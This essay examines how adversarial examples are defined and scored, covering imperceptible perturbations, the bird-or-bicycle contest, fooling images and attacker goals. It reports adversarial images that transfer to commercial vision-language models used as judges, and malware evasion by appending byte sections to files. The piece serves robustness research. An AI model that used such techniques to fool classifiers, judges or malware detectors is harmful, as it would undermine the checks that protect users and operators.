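A model that accepts both pictures and text could label attacked images far more cheaply than people. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports a somewhat encouraging result, in which an automated judge agreed with human graders on 99.0% of 300 items and was stricter than they were in all three disagreements. But the judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another model's answer matched it, which is a different task from deciding whether a small, damaged image still shows a frog.

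The results on 32-pixel pictures are mixed. GPT-4 recognised fewer attacked CIFAR-10 images than people did, so using it alone would have excluded many images that people could still recognise. In Borji's pilot, CLIP made the opposite error and recognised pictures that most viewers could not. Today's models are much stronger than either, which should make the first error less common but might make the second more common.

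A judge of this kind can also be attacked. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available CLIP models to make subtle changes to images, which then also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. An image made to fool a classifier might therefore fool the judge in the same way, and the evaluator would wrongly record that the picture had changed class. An evaluator could estimate how often this happens by having people label a sample of the attacked images at the same size.

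## Must an adversarial example stay recognisable?

Cut-offs, perceptual distances and human judges all exclude attacked images that no longer fit their original label. Researchers disagree about whether to exclude such images. Some require the change to be invisible, while others require only that the image still fit its label. A broader definition counts any error that an attacker causes on purpose, and some researchers hold that the answer depends on the attacker's goal.

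### An invisible change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for an image with an imperceptible change that alters a network's answer. They argued that a tiny change cannot turn one kind of object into another, so a network that changes its answer must be wrong, and nobody needs to look at the attacked image to confirm it. On MNIST, changes of typically about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of simple networks to zero.

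Papers still commonly introduce adversarial examples as pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* gives the practical reason for preferring such pairs: a visible change can put the true label in doubt.

But the argument shows only that an invisible change is enough to preserve the label. A visible change can preserve it too, since people can still name a frog under coloured speckle. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images made to fool several vision models also influenced the answers of people who had little time to look. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, quotes their objection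 that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, nobody could make one for people, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives. Borji adds that an attacker can wait until no one is watching, and that no one watches a system built to check millions of faces automatically.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says researchers limit the distance so that they can label attacked images easily, by giving each one the label of the picture it came from. On this account, they should make the limit as large as they can without changing any labels. He calls it a misconception that the limit is meant to keep changes invisible.

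Goodfellow also searched MNIST for the closest digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair was a 7 and a 9 with an L1 distance of 19.9. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was 116 from its original. An L1 cut-off of 60 would therefore reject the noisy 4 but let an attacker replace that 7 with a real 9. Half the distance between the pair is just under 10, so the customary MNIST limit of 10 is about as large as this dataset allows.

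### A visible change that people can still label

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no distance limit. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker with full access to the model submits any image that clearly shows either a bird or a bicycle. A single image that the model gives the other label breaks the defence. Half the prize money goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days.

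The contest depends on deciding which images are clear, and Brown and colleagues specified the procedure in detail:

1. At least three paid reviewers say whether the image contains a bird, and whether it contains a bicycle. They can answer "definitely" only if they are confident that no other reviewer would disagree.
2. They outline the largest bird or bicycle, which must fill at least half the image.
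3. They confirm that it is complete, that nothing hides part of it, and that it is a real bird or bicycle and not a toy or a drawing.
4. If any reviewer has doubts, the image does not count.

Defenders can appeal to a review board if they find an accepted image ambiguous. Before awarding the defence prize, the board also checks every image the reviewers rejected.

The rules require a defender's model to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, to stop defenders from submitting one that always abstains. The model can abstain on any number of the attackers' images.

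These rules do not require an original picture. An attacker can take a new photograph, or turn a picture of a bird into one of a bicycle, as long as the reviewers agree on what the final image shows. In a 2022 essay, Borji proposes a stricter condition that would exclude the bicycle, because the changed image must keep the true label of the original.

The main argument for this position is that it allows models to be tested on images that are far outside any distance limit but still have a correct answer. Brown and colleagues calculate that images within 16/255 of some ImageNet test picture make up a tiny share of all possible images. (Their formula gives about one in 10^47,354, although they print 10^4,494.) But this figure exaggerates how much distance limits leave out, because nearly all the remaining images are static that no reviewer would accept.

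The rules also leave out important cases. A model could classify every picture of static as a bird with complete confidence, without penalty. A bird half hidden by a branch does not count either, even if all three reviewers recognise it, and many unmodified 32-pixel CIFAR photographs would probably not get three "definitely" answers. The procedure also requires people to look at every successful attack, which is feasible for a contest but not for routine testing.

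### Any error caused on purpose

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and his co-authors defined adversarial examples by small worst-case changes. By 2017 he preferred a broader definition. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) count any input that an attacker designs to make a model produce an incorrect output. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which they wrote with others nine days later, uses nearly the same wording. Both posts argue that defence is hard because a model has to respond well to every possible input, although it normally receives only a tiny fraction of them.

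Goodfellow later explained that, under the definition, an attacker does not need to start from a clean image. His example is an ordinary phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model labelled only "material". The attack also does not have to succeed, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. The standard is correct behaviour rather than human perception, because people also make mistakes and fall for illusions, although their labels are often the best available guide to the truth.

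The "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) are the best example of images that fit only the broad definition. The paper produced them with an evolutionary search that keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each class. At each step, the search picks one of these images and alters it at random. The altered image then replaces the current best in every class where it scores higher.

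On MNIST, starting from random pixels, the search took fewer than 50 generations to find unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The search was less successful on ImageNet, where the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A version that generated regular patterns instead of separate pixels reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues think networks can be confident about unrecognisable images because a classifier divides the whole space of images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "lion" extends far beyond images that look like lions.

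They also suggest that an attacker could show a pattern of static to a face-recognition camera. People nearby might not realise that anyone was attacking the system, because the image would mean nothing to them.

The word "incorrect" is hard to apply to static. The photograph of the apple has a correct label, but none of the ten digits is a correct label for static, so it is unclear what the network should have answered.

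### The attacker's purpose

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, then ask what a real attacker would need to preserve. They distinguish five settings. The last column of the table shows how each one applies to a picture that an attack has made unrecognisable.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example | Would an unrecognisable picture work? |
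|---|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given item | They found no compelling case | No |
| The content of a given item | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | No, viewers want to see the match |
| A normal appearance | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards | No, the guards would notice |
| Some message or function | Spam, malware | No, the message or function would be lost |
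| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Yes |

Attackers often benefit from a less noticeable change, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service that attackers could attack only with an indistinguishable change. Viewers of the pirated boxing match, for example, accept cropping and borders. Papers often mention a subtly altered stop sign that fools self-driving cars, but an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless counted well over fifty recent papers on defences that used the standard rules, with a randomly chosen picture and a distance limit.

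They also show that these rules can exclude successful attacks that leave the digit readable. On MNIST, they treated every pixel within two steps of a bright pixel as part of the digit and attacked only the remaining background. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to zero for the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under the standard rules. Any distance limit loose enough to allow these images would also allow images of other digits. A simpler attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to find an error.

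If the recognisability requirement depends on the application, results for a copyright filter and a phone lock cannot be compared in one ranking. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that no obvious function can determine whether a change preserves content. They suggest testing models on types of alteration that were absent from training, which is practical but covers only the alterations the evaluator thinks of. In 2018 they found no realistic case that required changes to be indistinguishable, but they allow that one could still emerge.

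### A destroyed picture that a model calls "truck"

Suppose an attack changes a CIFAR photograph of a frog by an L1 distance of 1,000, leaving nothing recognisable, and the model classifies the result as a truck. The attack fails under any definition that requires the change to be invisible. The reviewers in the bird-or-bicycle contest would also reject the picture. Gilmer and colleagues would count the attack as a success only if the attacker did not need to preserve anything about the original image.

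Under the broad definition, whether an unrecognisable picture counts as an adversarial example depends on what its correct label is. If the label describes the image the picture was made from, "frog" is correct, but the picture may no longer contain the information the model needs to identify it. If the label describes what the picture now shows, none of the ten classes is correct, so a model that must choose one of them cannot avoid an error.

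This changes if "no class" is an allowed answer. Suppose an attack on 100 pictures leaves 80 recognisable and makes 20 unrecognisable. Model A always picks one of the ten classes and labels 60 of the 80 correctly. Model B labels only 56 correctly, but it answers "no class" for all 20 unrecognisable pictures.

| Treatment of the 20 ruined pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is wrong | 60% | 56% |
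| Leave them out | 75% | 70% |
| Count each one as a failed attack | 80% | 76% |
| "No class" is the correct answer | 60% | 76% |

Under the first three rules, a ruined picture affects both models equally, so Model A ranks higher. Model B ranks higher only when "no class" can be correct. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* applies the third rule to images beyond its cut-off because the worst of them no longer resemble anything in CIFAR. That is a good reason not to count it as an error when the model fails to label a ruined picture of a frog as "frog", but a poor reason to count the label "truck" as correct.

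The paper's networks could in principle have indicated "no class", because their ten sigmoid outputs can all be close to zero at once. Dividing each output by their sum hides how small the outputs were. If the output is 0.02 for "truck" and 0.001 for each of the other nine classes, the normalised value for "truck" is 0.02 / 0.029, or 69%, which would pass the researchers' 40% confidence filter.

Borji's 2022 essay suggests the less strict standard that a model should not be confident when the true label is uncertain. A ten-class model could meet this standard by giving each class a probability of about 10%, even without an option to abstain.

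Adding a class for unrecognisable pictures is not always enough to teach a model to identify them. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class to MNIST and filled it with fooling images. The search then found new images that fooled the retrained network, again with 99.99% confidence. They repeated this for 15 rounds, until the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but it did not help. On ImageNet, however, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

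However, the ImageNet network had learned to sort pictures partly by how they were made, when it should have sorted them only by whether they showed anything. Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator, and it put 45 of them in the class for fooling images.

### Files that must still run

The malware half of *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* avoids most of this difficulty. An attacker who alters a malicious program needs it to keep working. The researchers therefore set no distance limit and let the attacker append an unused section of any length to the file, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

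These attacks worked very well on ordinary detectors. Adding the 41 most harmless-looking byte sequences got every malicious file past a detector that looks for short sequences of bytes. Against MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, 95.4% of the files got through. The non-negative version of MalConv let through only 0.6%. Those were small files in which the added section made up half of the result, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. An attack that doubled the size of the input would look absurdly large in an image experiment, but here it counts as evasion because the program still does its damage.

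A ruined file also has a correct label. If an attacker breaks a program so that it no longer runs, "harmless" is a reasonable answer. The non-negative detector gives that answer by default, so its harmless class serves as the "no class" option that CIFAR-10's image labels lack.

The test is imperfect because checking what a file does can mean running it, and the researchers mention malware that hides its behaviour or detects that it is in a virtual machine. Gilmer and colleagues criticise other malware defences for assuming that attackers make only small changes to a list of features, when real malware authors can encrypt or rewrite large parts of a program. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* also restricts the attacker, to adding material, and defends this as the easiest method and a common one. This restriction is about the effort an attack takes and does not determine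 whether the altered file is still malware.

### Pictures that only the model still recognises

The counterpart to the destroyed frog is a destroyed truck that the model still classifies as "truck". Borji's reversed attack of July 2026 makes such pictures by lowering the loss for the original label at each step, while keeping the image at least a set L2 distance from the original. At a distance of 16, the network still classified every CIFAR-10 picture correctly with near-certainty, although the five viewers in the pilot could hardly recognise any.

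Szegedy and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this effect. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, but their network still classified 51% of them correctly.

By standard measures, this behaviour is a success. The model keeps the original label, so its robust accuracy does not fall. Its confidence also appears perfectly calibrated, because it is almost certain and its label always matches the original. Two detectors that rely on the model's outputs flagged none of the images. A third, which compares the network's internal features with those of ordinary pictures, flagged all of them, but it flagged none once the attack included a small added penalty. Adversarial training did not help either, as a model trained this way, with 45% robust accuracy under ordinary attacks, kept the original label on every image.

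The success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Borji's formal condition requires only a large distance from the original image and an unchanged classification. A photograph of a different truck would usually satisfy it, since two unrelated CIFAR pictures with uniformly distributed pixel values are about 22.6 apart in L2. Like the standard definition, the condition does not consider whether people can recognise the image, so the evidence that these images are unrecognisable comes from the small pilot.

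It is also debatable whether the model is wrong. A second network, which played no part in the attack, labelled 48.5% of the pictures correctly at a distance of 16, compared with 14.5% for random noise of the same size. The images therefore contained information about their class that people could not use. Some of it may have survived from the photograph, but the attack may also have added some, because it pushed each image towards its original label. On ImageNet pictures, a second network recognised almost nothing at the largest distances, so the evidence for the class there was mostly specific to the attacked network.

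If perturbations turned a picture of a frog and a picture of a truck into the same unrecognisable array of pixels, the standard score would count the answer "truck" as an error for the frog picture and as robustness for the truck picture. It would count "no class" as an error for both.

### Disagreements about words and about scores

Part of this dispute is about vocabulary, since the model is the same whether the destroyed frog is called an adversarial example or a "fooling image". Goodfellow says that the field has no standard definition of an adversarial example, and authors can avoid confusion by stating which definition they use.

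Researchers can also agree on the definition and still disagree about scoring. Goodfellow was a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, and they all use the same broad definition. The paper argues that a defence which makes more errors on ordinary pictures should count as less secure, because an attacker can simply submit ordinary pictures until one fails. In a separate subsection, Goodfellow argues for weighing the two kinds of error by how often attacks are likely to occur. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, the expected accuracy is

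(1 − q) · accuracy on clean images + q · accuracy under attack

For one ImageNet defence, this calculation favours the defended model over an undefended one only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs.

Goodfellow has the broadest definition and *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* has one of the narrowest, yet both would exclude the destroyed frog from a score based on distance. Goodfellow regards that score as a "toy game" for basic research, in which an image counts only if it can safely be given the original image's label. He would still want a model to handle the destroyed picture sensibly, but would need a different test to measure that.

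Whether a model should lose points for labelling the picture a truck depends on how its answers will be used. In a photo library, a meaningless picture in the "truck" folder does little harm. On a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face, the same kind of mistake lets a thief in, even though the phone could have responded correctly by staying locked.
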